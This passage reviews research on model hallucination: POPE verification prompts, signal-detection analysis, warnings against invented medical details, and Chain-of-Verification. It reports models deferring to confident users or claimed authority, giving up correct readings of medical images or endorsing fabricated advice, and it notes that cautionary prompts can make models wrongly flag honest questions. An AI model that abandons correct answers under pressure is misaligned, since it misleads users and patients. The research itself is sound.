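The instruction removed a smaller share of false alarms on the harder splits, but a larger number, because those splits had more false alarms to begin with. With the instruction, LLaVA-1.5 still got about one in six adversarial questions wrong.

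The instruction lowered accuracy by 6 points on questions about present objects and raised it by 6.3, 7.5 and 13.1 points on questions about absent ones in the random, popular and adversarial splits. By the break-even rule from the first section, it raises overall accuracy only if absent objects make up more than 49%, 45% and 31% of the questions, respectively. About half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. If users ask mostly about objects that are in the picture, with fewer than 31% of questions about absent ones, the instruction would lower accuracy on all three splits.

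### Figures that disagree

The published results for the adversarial split are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report that precision rose from 74.7% to 81.6%. Before the change, the model gave 1,344 correct "yes" answers, which implies 1,344/0.747 = 1,799 "yes" answers in total, 455 of them false alarms. Afterwards it gave 1,254 correct "yes" answers, which implies 1,254/0.816 = 1,537 in total, 283 of them false alarms. The model therefore gained 172 correct answers on absent objects and lost 90 on present ones, a net gain of 82, but the net gain in the table of fixes and breaks is 106.

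Rounding could explain a difference of a few answers, but not 24. The reported fall in "yes" answers also supports the lower figure, since 8.8% of 3,000 is 264 answers, and 264 − 90 − 90 = 84. But the F1 scores support 106, because they imply 196 fewer false alarms, and 196 − 90 = 106. The same calculation gives exactly the reported net results on the other two splits, −1 and +22.

So the precision and the shares of "yes" answers look more doubtful than the counts of fixes and breaks. The random split gives another sign of this. Fixes and breaks there add up to 177 changed answers, and even if every one went from "yes" to "no", the share of "yes" answers could fall by only 6.1 points, less than the reported 6.4. Neither set of figures reverses the main result, since accuracy on the adversarial split rose by 2.7 points on one and by 3.5 on the other.

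### A higher threshold for "yes"

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates a better eye from a more cautious answer. It assumes that the model has some internal evidence for each object and says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let *H* be the share of present objects that get a "yes" and *F* the share of absent objects that do. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

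sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

Sensitivity is higher when the model separates present from absent objects more cleanly. The threshold is 0 when the model leans neither way and negative when it leans towards "yes". The counts above give:

| Split | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
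| Random | 2.48 | 2.65 | −0.02 | 0.35 |
| Popular | 2.18 | 2.24 | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| Adversarial | 1.74 | 1.87 | −0.39 | −0.04 |

The instruction raised the threshold for answering "yes" by a similar amount each time, between 0.31 and 0.37. On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5 had been strongly biased towards "yes", and the increase brought it close to neutral. On the random split it was already neutral, so a similar increase made it too cautious about answering "yes". This conservative shift accounts for most of the difference between the splits.

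Sensitivity (*d′*) also rose slightly, by 0.06 to 0.17. This could be a small real improvement, but the calculation assumes that the evidence varies equally for present and absent objects. The three increases are not independent, because they rest on the same questions about present objects. Changes of this size can also occur when only bias changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that when researchers deliberately manipulated the response bias of language models, *d′* changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and that the threshold changed more, as it did here.

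Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, pushed models the other way by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the questions. The accuracy of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B on the random split rose from 86.7% to 90.2%. It rose because the model had been saying "yes" to only 39% of the questions and now said it to 46%; the instruction can hardly have helped it see better. Yin and colleagues therefore ask researchers who propose a remedy to report how many correct answers it turns into wrong ones.

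In their tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 43% of the adversarial questions, while the figures from Huang and colleagues imply about 60% for the same model on the same split. The two teams may have worded the request or read the answers differently. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) shows how much a small choice of this kind can matter. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several tokens for "yes", with and without a capital letter or a space in front. Scoring the answers by comparing two tokens that the model never writes at that point raised its apparent share of "yes" answers from 45% to 76% and lowered its adversarial F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%, though its actual answers were identical.

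Huang and colleagues compared runs within a single set-up and let the models write out their answers, so this mistake probably doesn't explain their result. But the result may not carry over to other set-ups. Where LLaVA-1.5 already answers "yes" too rarely, the same instruction would probably lower its score on the adversarial questions as well.

Other changes to the prompt can move the threshold for answering "yes" much further. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) put the prompt text inside the picture. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE rose from 80.2% to 84.3%, but LLaVA-1.5 fell from 84.0% to 55.0% and InstructBLIP from 74.4% to 54.0%, because both began answering "yes" to 99% of the questions.

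Some of the 90 or so breaks may not be errors. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the photographs and found that 9.3% of the objects that POPE counts as present, about 140 of the 1,500, were not visible. In one case, the object labeled "motorcycle" was a scooter. Another 13.8% were ambiguous. An instruction to say "yes" only to clearly visible objects should affect exactly these cases, but nobody can tell how many of the breaks were corrections without a list of the broken questions.

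Newer models still differ in how readily they answer "yes". *SAVAA* (2026) reports POPE scores with no remedy applied, averaged over three collections of pictures. On popular questions, Qwen3-VL-8B has a precision of 86.6% and a recall of 91.4%, so it answers "yes" to about 53% of them. InternVL3.5-8B has a precision of 77.6% and a recall of 92.6%, so it answers "yes" to about 60%. A push towards "no" could plausibly help InternVL3.5 and would probably do little for Qwen3-VL, but Huang and colleagues tested neither model.

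### What the attention measurements show

The instruction lowered the image's share of attention in most of LLaVA-1.5's layers. Huang and colleagues measured this on 500 random-split questions, at the last position before the answer. The image's share fell by 17 points in layer 1, by two to four points in the middle layers they list, and by only 0.2 points in layer 23. The instruction itself received 38–60% of the attention in the first 16 layers.

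Less attention to the image does not necessarily mean a worse answer, so it may not explain why the model became more cautious. Jayakumar and Thilak found that on 3,000 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 paid more attention to the image when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, by about half a standard deviation. They tested only one model, compressed to run on a small graphics card, so the finding may not generalize.

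*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) tested whether attention affects answers by moving attention in the late layers away from the system prompt, which turned some "yes" answers into "no". In one example, the model was asked whether an odd picture showed a normal scene. Its answer switched from "yes" to "no", but its explanation described the scene in terms such as "not typical" both times, so it had evidently detected the oddity even when it answered "yes". This supports the idea that attention can affect how readily a model agrees without changing what it extracts from the picture. It doesn't show that a verification prompt works this way, because the experiment changed attention to a different part of the input.

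Huang and colleagues also wanted to know whether any added text would have the same effect, so they compared the instruction with a "neutral" prompt. For this they used attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention:

*H* = −Σ *a*ᵢ log *a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the share of attention on token *i*. Entropy is 0 when all the attention is on one token and log *n* when it is spread evenly over *n* tokens. Entropy in layers 14 to 16 fell by 17–23% with the neutral prompt but changed by only 2–4% with the verification prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that a request to verify has an effect that extra text alone does not.

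However, the neutral prompt also urges caution. Its text, printed in an appendix, tells the model to describe only what is "ACTUALLY VISIBLE", leave out anything it is unsure of, avoid relying on prior knowledge and use hedging language. The experiment therefore compares two cautionary prompts, and the difference in entropy could come from their length, their layout or their focus, since one is about descriptions and the other about a single object. A paragraph on an unrelated subject would have been a better control. The study also doesn't report accuracy for the neutral prompt, so we don't know whether it too made the model say "no" more often.

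The entropy measurements are also unstable. In a pilot with 100 questions, the verification prompt raised entropy in layer 15 by 27%, but with 500 questions it lowered entropy by 3%.

### Adding the instruction only to risky questions

Since the instruction helps on some questions and harms on others, Huang and colleagues tried to add it only where it was likely to help. They call the method Risk-aware Selective Prompting. It has three steps:

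1. The model reads the picture and the plain question without writing anything, and a program records one number as a measure of its uncertainty.
2. The program compares this number with a threshold that the researchers fixed in advance.
3. If the number is above the threshold, the model answers with the instruction added. Otherwise it answers the plain question.

For LLaVA-1.5, the uncertainty score is the attention entropy in layer 23, and the threshold is 1.82, roughly the entropy of attention spread evenly over six tokens. Entropy was no better than chance for InstructBLIP, possibly because that model compresses images heavily, so its score is instead one minus the probability of the most likely first token. For example, if that token is "yes" with a probability of 70%, the uncertainty is 0.3.

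The researchers set the thresholds on 910 questions from the random split and kept them for all later tests. With these thresholds, LLaVA-1.5 received the instruction on 5–7% of questions and InstructBLIP on 10–14%. The table gives F1 in per cent. The oracle column shows the highest F1 LLaVA-1.5 could reach if the instruction were added only where it would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

| Model and split | No instruction | Always on | Selective | Oracle |
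|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 89.6 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 92.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 86.4 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 81.0 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 | – |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 83.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 | – |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.6 | – |

Using the instruction only on uncertain questions avoids the small losses from using it on every question, but for LLaVA-1.5 it gains only 0.1 to 0.3 points over no instruction. InstructBLIP does better, with statistically significant gains on the popular and adversarial splits. Adding "Be careful." to every question did not change InstructBLIP's adversarial score, but adding it only to uncertain ones raised the score by 0.8 points.

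There is some doubt about the random-split result for LLaVA-1.5. Huang and colleagues describe it as a test on 2,000 questions they had not used to set the threshold, but elsewhere they give the same scores for the full split, which would include the 910 questions they had used.

On the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 did better when every question included the instruction, because the instruction corrected more than two wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. F1 was 81.2% when 10% of questions included the instruction, 82.2% when half did and 82.7% when all did.

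The oracle reaches 86.2% by using the instruction on only the 6.6% of adversarial questions where it corrects a wrong answer. The selective method used the instruction about as often but gained only 0.2 points instead of 5.2, so it must have mostly chosen the wrong questions.

One reason is that the researchers chose the uncertainty signal for how well it predicts whether the instruction will change an answer, and a change can make a correct answer wrong as well as correct a wrong one. The signal also isn't very good at predicting changes. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen question whose answer changes has a higher signal than one whose answer doesn't, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Layer 23 scored 0.60 on the random split and 0.67 on the other two.

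The choice of layer was also unreliable. Layer 30 scored best in the 100-question pilot, at 0.675, but scored 0.298 on 489 questions, where high entropy instead predicted that an answer would stay the same. If answers changed at the same rate as on the full random split, only about six of the 100 pilot answers changed, far too few to rank 32 layers. Using this method on another model would require a larger set of questions with known answers, access to the model's attention or token probabilities, and an extra pass over every question.

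### Free descriptions

POPE questions name the object in advance. To measure invented objects in a free description, researchers often use CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced. It compares the objects in a description with human labels and captions for the picture, and gives two rates:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

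CHAIRₛ = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

If a description mentions eight objects and two of them aren't in the picture, CHAIRᵢ is 25%. CHAIRₛ is the share of sentences that mention an object not in the picture, though later work often counts whole captions instead of sentences.

These rates depend heavily on how the request is worded. In the original POPE paper, Li and colleagues asked the first LLaVA for "a short caption" and found that 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were invented. When they asked for "a brief description", the figure was 18.8%, and the share of captions with at least one invented object rose from 33% to 63%. The descriptions were longer, which left more room for mistakes. This variation was one of their reasons for designing a test with yes-or-no questions.

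Huang and colleagues tested whether attention entropy could predict which descriptions would contain invented objects. Entropy measured before the model started writing had an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance (0.5). Average entropy during writing had an AUROC of 0.63.

The difference makes sense because "Is there a fork in the image?" names the doubtful object, so any uncertainty about it can show up before the model answers. "Describe this picture" mentions no object, and the model may not invent a fork until it describes the table in its third sentence. By then it is too late to put an instruction before the answer, so the model would have to start again or review what it had written.

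## A cautionary prompt against invented details in medical cases

False premises also mislead models when the input is only text. In August 2025, Mahmud Omar and a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published an experiment in *Communications Medicine*. They put one invented medical detail into each of 300 patient cases and counted how often six language models treated it as real. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%.

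### Planting a false detail

Physicians designed the cases, which were short written descriptions of a patient. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the invented details as made-up diseases, symptoms and tests. The models first interpreted the cases with no extra guidance. In a second round, the researchers added a line reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate.

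Suppose a vignette about joint pain mentions that the patient has "Marlow–Venn syndrome", a condition made up for this report and not taken from the team's cases. In MAD-Bench, a model could compare the question with the picture, but here nothing else in the text contradicts the detail, so the model has to recognize the term as unfamiliar. The word "syndrome" makes it easy to continue as if the condition were real, because the model has learned from thousands of real syndromes that causes, signs and treatment usually follow.

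The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or didn't mention it. That last option is lenient, because a model that doesn't mention Marlow–Venn syndrome gives no false information about it, but the doctor doesn't learn about the error in the notes.

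### How much one line changed

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later ran the same kind of test on GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4o, in *New Model, Old Risks?*. The table gives the share of cases in which a model accepted the invented detail. The row for the other five models is an estimate from the averages, assuming all six models count equally.

| Model | Without warning | With warning | Fall in points | Share of errors removed |
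|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 30 | 57% |
| The other five, on average | about 69% | about 48% | about 20 | about 30% |
| All six, on average | 66% | 44% | 22 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (later test) | 65% | 7.67% | 57 | 88% |

With the warning, the six models still accepted the invention in 44 of every 100 such cases on average, and GPT-4o, the best of them, in 23. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said that the reminder cut the errors "nearly in half". This is too generous for the average, which fell by a third, and slightly too modest for GPT-4o. The worst model, a version of DeepSeek, accepted the invention in more than 80% of cases without the warning. (Medical Economics also gives the range across the six models as 50% to 82.7%, which doesn't fit with GPT-4o doing best at 53%.)

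GPT-5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4o by default. If both tests used 300 cases, which would fit the figure of 7.67% (23 out of 300), the 12-point gap is about three times its standard error and so unlikely to be chance. Yet the warning removed nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5's errors, although with 300 cases, sampling error alone would leave its true error rate with the warning anywhere from about 5% to 11%. MiniCPM also scored poorly by default on MAD-Bench and improved greatly with the instruction. GPT-5 can probably often detect that a term is unfamiliar but writes about it anyway unless the prompt encourages doubt.

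The MAD-Bench experiment did not show whether its 240-word checklist was necessary. Here, a single line with no checklist removed more than half of GPT-4o's errors, so permission to doubt the input may account for much of the benefit of such prompts. But the line also warned the model that the case might contain a false detail. Every case did contain one, so the warning was always right, which it would not be in ordinary use.

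### Why lowering the temperature did not help

The team also tried lowering the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token. Medical Economics reports that this had no real effect on the hallucination rate. The mathematics gives little reason to expect an effect, though the result sounds surprising because people often describe temperature as a dial between creative and cautious answers.

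Before choosing a token, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ for each candidate *i*. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, the model uses its learned probabilities as they are. A lower *T* makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. As *T* approaches zero, the most likely token is chosen practically every time.

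Suppose a model can open its answer by either accepting the invented syndrome or questioning it. In one vignette, the probability that it opens by accepting the syndrome is 70% at *T* = 1, 84% at *T* = 0.5, and 100% at *T* = 0. In a second vignette, the corresponding probabilities are 30%, 16%, and 0%. Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent on each vignette but no more sceptical overall, since it still accepts the syndrome half the time on average at every temperature.

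If a model is already more likely to accept the invented detail in most cases, lowering the temperature could increase errors. The team found no real change, which would make sense if the models' responses to most vignettes were already nearly certain, or if the increases and decreases cancelled out. A warning, by contrast, can change how the model is more likely to begin its answer.

A more recent experiment confirms that models still accept invented details at a temperature of zero, though it didn't compare this with higher settings. For *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions included something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious bracket system named among real ones. Of the 500 answers, 65 contained an error that could change a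 patient's treatment, and nearly all of these errors were of a kind that the coding rules applied only to questions with an invented element. Allaf and Ozcan also warn that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time.

### Real terms that sound invented

A model may have learned as little about a rare disease as about an invented one, and both names can look plausible. A warning that makes it flag unfamiliar terms as doubtful could therefore also make it flag real but rare ones. To measure this, researchers would have to include rare diseases and uncommon tests in some vignettes and count how often the model wrongly flags them. Neither Mount Sinai nor Medical Economics mentions such an experiment.

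A small rate of false alarms could matter, because invented details are presumably much less common in hospital notes than in the experiment. If 20 of 1,000 cases contained a false detail, then at GPT-4o's rates the warning would prevent about six of the 11 errors the model would otherwise make. If the warning also caused the model to question a real detail in only 1% of the other 980 cases, it would add about ten false alarms.

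*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both honest and deceptive questions, but with common misconceptions about cancer instead of invented terms. In one question, someone says that their mother has advanced lymphoma and will get no treatment, and asks what to expect. But even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. A model that only describes palliative care may do so kindly and accurately, yet leave the family with the dangerous belief that the lymphoma can't be treated.

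To build the test, researchers collected 994 cancer myths and had language models write patient questions based on them. The researchers kept the questions that an earlier model had answered without noticing the myth, so the set is deliberately hard. Cancer specialists then checked a selection and confirmed a false premise in 585 questions. They found none in another 150, which became the honest questions.

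None of the 17 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully corrected more than 43% of the false premises. The researchers then added precautionary prompts and refined them with GEPA, a program that searches for better wording. With these prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 80% of the false premises, but it also reported one in 41% of the questions that had none. The prompts lowered scores on other medical tests by an average of 10% in relative terms, which would reduce a score of 80% to 72%.

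The 41% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary honest questions, because a language model wrote these questions around myths and a second model treated them as misleading before the specialists found nothing wrong with them. They are easy to mistake for deceptive questions, much like a real disease with a name that sounds made up. Even so, if "identified" and "fully corrected" mean roughly the same thing, the gain on false premises was at least 37 points. By the break-even rule, a loss of up to 41 points on honest questions could cancel that gain unless about half or more of the questions were deceptive.

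We can't tell from this result how many false alarms Omar's one-line warning causes. An optimised prompt may push a model much further towards suspicion than a brief reminder does, and misconceptions about treatment differ from non-existent syndromes. But the result does show that a large gain on false premises can come with a large shift towards suspicion, so GPT-5's fall from 65% to under 8% needs to be checked for a similar shift before a hospital relies on it.

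### What counts as a correction

Readers may miss a correct warning if it takes up little of the answer. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of misconceptions in real health questions, physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, a model may warn a patient against a dangerous diet and then explain at length what to monitor while following it. Ten answers are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show why an answer that passes the invented-detail test isn't always safe. An answer that calls Marlow–Venn syndrome doubtful in one sentence and then suggests a treatment for it would be hard to classify under the test's definition, since it both expresses uncertainty and elaborates.

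Automated grading can make this problem worse. Allaf and Ozcan's program counted an answer as describing a fabricated protocol only if the answer was long enough and contained no hedging phrases from a set list. If a cautionary prompt only led the model to add "this may not be established" to the same advice, the fabrication rate measured this way would fall.

The remaining errors also vary in seriousness. In the same orthodontic test, 90% of the answers contained a hallucination, but only 13% contained one that could affect treatment. Most of the difference came from citations that the researchers could not verify. By their definition, the five models ranged from 73% to 100% on hallucinations of any kind, but only from 10% to 16% on clinically important ones. The 44 invented details accepted per 100 cases in the Mount Sinai study probably also range from harmless to dangerous, since an invented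 symptom that the model mentions in passing matters less than an invented disease that it recommends treating.

### Hospital notes, unsafe orders and medical images

The Mount Sinai team said in 2025 that it would next use real patient records. In February 2026, researchers from Mount Sinai and elsewhere published a study of nine models and more than a million prompts in *The Lancet Digital Health*. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) says they took real hospital discharge summaries and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each, such as telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that models can repeat such claims when they appear in realistic notes. This extends the original finding from invented terms to bad advice in familiar words. Such advice contains no unfamiliar name to signal the error, so a warning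 that works on made-up syndromes may not work as well on it.

In a larger experiment, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* tested 20 models on about ten million prompts that posed safety or ethical dilemmas, with or without the reminder "verify or escalate if unsafe". The reminder lowered the share of potentially harmful decisions from 16.6% to 10.1%, a relative reduction of about 39%. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that 19 of the 20 models improved.

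Some prompts added social pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Invoking authority and saying that someone else would take responsibility produced the most harmful answers. But the reminder also lowered the rate when there was no pressure, from 14–16% to 8–10%, so it must do more than help models resist authority.

Unlike the warning about inaccurate information, this cue gives the model something specific to do when it detects a problem, but it could also make the model too cautious. A model that escalated every decision would make no harmful choices but would be useless on a busy ward, so a hospital would need to know how often the cue causes needless escalation. The experiment used prepared scenarios and did not measure harm to patients.

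Pressure from a user can make a model give up a correct answer about a medical image. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asks the model to confirm a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best proprietary model, gave up a correct answer in 46% of these trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Some models built for medicine did so in more than 95%, though part of this was a general failure to follow instructions. Pressure was most effective when the user claimed to be a senior physician. We can't infer from the Mount Sinai results how well a one-line warning would work here, because the model has to defend a correct reading of an image against someone who claims to know better.

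## Chain-of-Verification: checking a draft with separate questions

All the instructions described so far act before the model answers. A long answer contains many claims that can't be listed in a prompt in advance, so another approach is to have the model write a draft and then check its claims. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) turned this into a fixed procedure in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. On biographies, the procedure halved the number of false statements while losing few true ones, but it brought little or no overall gain in a later test on newer models.

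### From draft to final list

One model carries out all four steps. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate them with a request for politicians born in New York, which ChatGPT had answered badly:

1. Draft: the model answers as usual. Its list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. Plan: the model receives the request and the draft, and writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
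3. Answer: the model answers each question. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. Revise: the model receives the draft with the questions and answers, and writes a final list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

A model can correct its own mistake without new information because a separate question can focus on the fact that matters. A request for politicians born in New York brings up people with strong ties to the city, while a question about one person's birthplace is only about where that person was born. In one test, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. These figures measure different things, since the model can correctly answer that a politician was born in Chicago after wrongly including that politician in the list.

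The wording of the questions matters too. ChatGPT correctly gave Fumio Kishida's date of birth as 29 July 1957 when asked for it, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July. But in MAD-Bench, "what" questions misled models more than yes-or-no questions did. The two findings are compatible because the misleading questions in both cases contain a false claim. "What colour is the cat?" implies that there is a cat, and the yes-or-no question about Kishida includes the wrong date. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" avoids this problem by leaving out the doubtful claim.

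### Hiding the draft from the checker

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four variants, which differ in what the model has in its context while it checks. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for a short draft with ten questions.

| Variant | What the model sees when it answers a question | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, all the questions and its earlier answers | 3 |
| Two-step | All the questions and its earlier answers | 4 |
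| Factored | One question | 13 |
| Factor and revise | One question, followed by a separate comparison with the draft | 23 |

In the joint variant, the model answers the verification questions with its draft in the input. If the draft says Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked for her birthplace, and the check may repeat the mistake. The two-step variant leaves the draft out of the input at this stage, and the factored variant also answers each question in a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence the next. The factored prompts can run at the same time, so response time need not grow as fast as the amount of computation.

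In factor and revise, the model compares its verification answers with the draft in a separate step for each claim, labelling the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The prompts present the verification answers as coming "from another source", although the same model wrote them. This might make it easier for the model to contradict its draft, but the researchers did not test the phrase separately.

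A badly chosen question can also make a true claim look false. In the paper's example of an inconsistency, a draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, and the model answers that Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836. Both dates are correct, but they refer to different events, so the model would be wrong to remove the first because of the second.

### The 2023 results

The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so every prompt included a few worked examples. The baseline was the same model with similar examples but no verification.

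Two of the tests used questions whose answers are lists. One had 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city, with answers from the database Wikidata. The other had 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong items per question.

| Method | Wikidata: correct | Wrong | Precision | Categories: correct | Wrong | Precision |
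|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 0.55 | 4.05 | 12% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 0.30 | 1.69 | 15% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 21% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 0.52 | 1.52 | 22% |

Across all the Wikidata questions, the baseline produced about 33 correct names and 165 wrong ones. The two-step variant left about 21 correct and 38 wrong. It removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the correct ones, a larger loss than the "relatively small reduction" the researchers describe. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining names were still wrong.

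Wrong verification answers could explain most of the lost names. If the model answered 70% of its questions correctly and dropped every name that failed the check, it would keep about 23 of the 33 correct names. The three variants kept between 21 and 23.

The category results are less certain because some of the published figures disagree. With 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong items per question, the two-step variant should have a precision of 49%, not 21%. The factored variant's figures also differ slightly, at 25% against 22%. The loss of correct items looks small for both variants, but at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

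In the third test, the model had to answer 418 questions from memory. Each question called for several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. The factored variant raised F1 from 39% to 48%, precision from 40% to 50%, and recall from 38% to 46%. Here, verification added correct answers as well as removing wrong ones. One reason may be that a question about a date can supply the right date, while a question about Clinton's birthplace doesn't give the model another politician to replace her with.

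For the biographies, the researchers used FActScore, a measure that splits a text into single facts and has a language model with access to reference documents check each one. The score is the percentage of facts that the documents support. Multiplying it by the average number of facts gives a rough count of true and false statements per biography:

| Method | FActScore | Facts | Supported | Unsupported |
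|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The separate comparison step helped. Factor and revise, which includes this step, removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones, while the simpler factored variant removed about 20% of the supported facts.

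An ordinary request to reason did not have this effect. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat, a model trained to follow instructions, it did worse on all the list and short-answer tests. Its wrong names per Wikidata question rose from 3.9 to 8.9, while its biography score barely changed (41.3 to 41.1). These scores are not directly comparable with those of Llama 65B, which received different prompts.

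### When the answer gets shorter

FActScore measures only the share of facts that are supported, so a model can improve its score by leaving out what it is unsure of. To test the effect of length, Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2's biographies to ten sentences. This raised the score only from 41.3 to 42.7, so shortness alone can't explain a gain of 15 points. But removing the most doubtful claims could raise the score much more than cutting off the end of a text.

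Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, tested factor and revise on two Llama 3.1 models. They scored the output with VeriScore, which also penalises missing information. VeriScore extracts checkable claims and compares them with search results. Its recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target number, capped at 100%. The target for biographies was 43, so a biography with 12 claims, all supported, would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 28% and an F1 of 44%.

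The table gives F1 on four sets of requests for long factual answers. "Retrieval" means the model also received passages from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages.

| Model and method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no verification | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification with retrieval | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
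| Retrieval only | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no verification | 63.1 | 51.0 | 65.3 | 28.9 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 44.1 | 38.7 | 51.3 | 25.1 |

Verification made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's F1 by 4 to 19 points. Chen and colleagues explain that the revised answers had high precision but were often shorter, so recall was much lower. GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the larger model's verified answers over its unverified ones in only 31–39% of comparisons.

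The set-up put short answers at a disadvantage because the prompts asked for as many specific details as possible. Chen and colleagues were also promoting a rival method and had adapted someone else's implementation of Chain-of-Verification. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt that the 2023 gains would hold for a user who wants a full answer.

Both kinds of score have further weaknesses. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that FActScore and VeriScore give credit for true claims even when the claims are irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that gave long answers, though these were training methods and the size of the effect may differ for Chain-of-Verification. The researchers also found that the choice of recall target could change the results more than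 any of the methods did.

Other ways of checking a model's confidence also tend to reduce errors by making the model say less. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), two such methods reduced wrong answers mainly by having the model decline to answer, and they also removed many correct answers. The paper's alternative, which trains a model to verify its claims, lost fewer correct answers.

Huang therefore separates the share of answers that are wrong, *R*, from the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. The second is *C* × *R*, where *C* is the share of questions the model answers. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After a change that makes it more cautious, it answers 50 and gets 15 wrong. Its wrong answers have fallen from 40 to 15, but its correct ones have also fallen, from 60 to 35.

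*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) applied Chain-of-Verification to programming problems and stories, which don't involve factual questions, using newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Most models produced more varied or unusual work, usually by a relative 2–8%, while the quality measures changed little. The experiment did not measure hallucination, so it does not show whether the checks made these models more accurate.

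### Checking regions of a picture

For images, *R-CoV* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-form verification questions, which can be unstable, with fixed requests to locate and describe objects. If the model's draft mentions a handbag, the model gives the coordinates of a box around it, and a program draws that box on the picture. The model then describes the contents of the box seven times. In one example, the model had put the box around a hand, and none of its descriptions mentioned a handbag, so the final answer left the handbag out.

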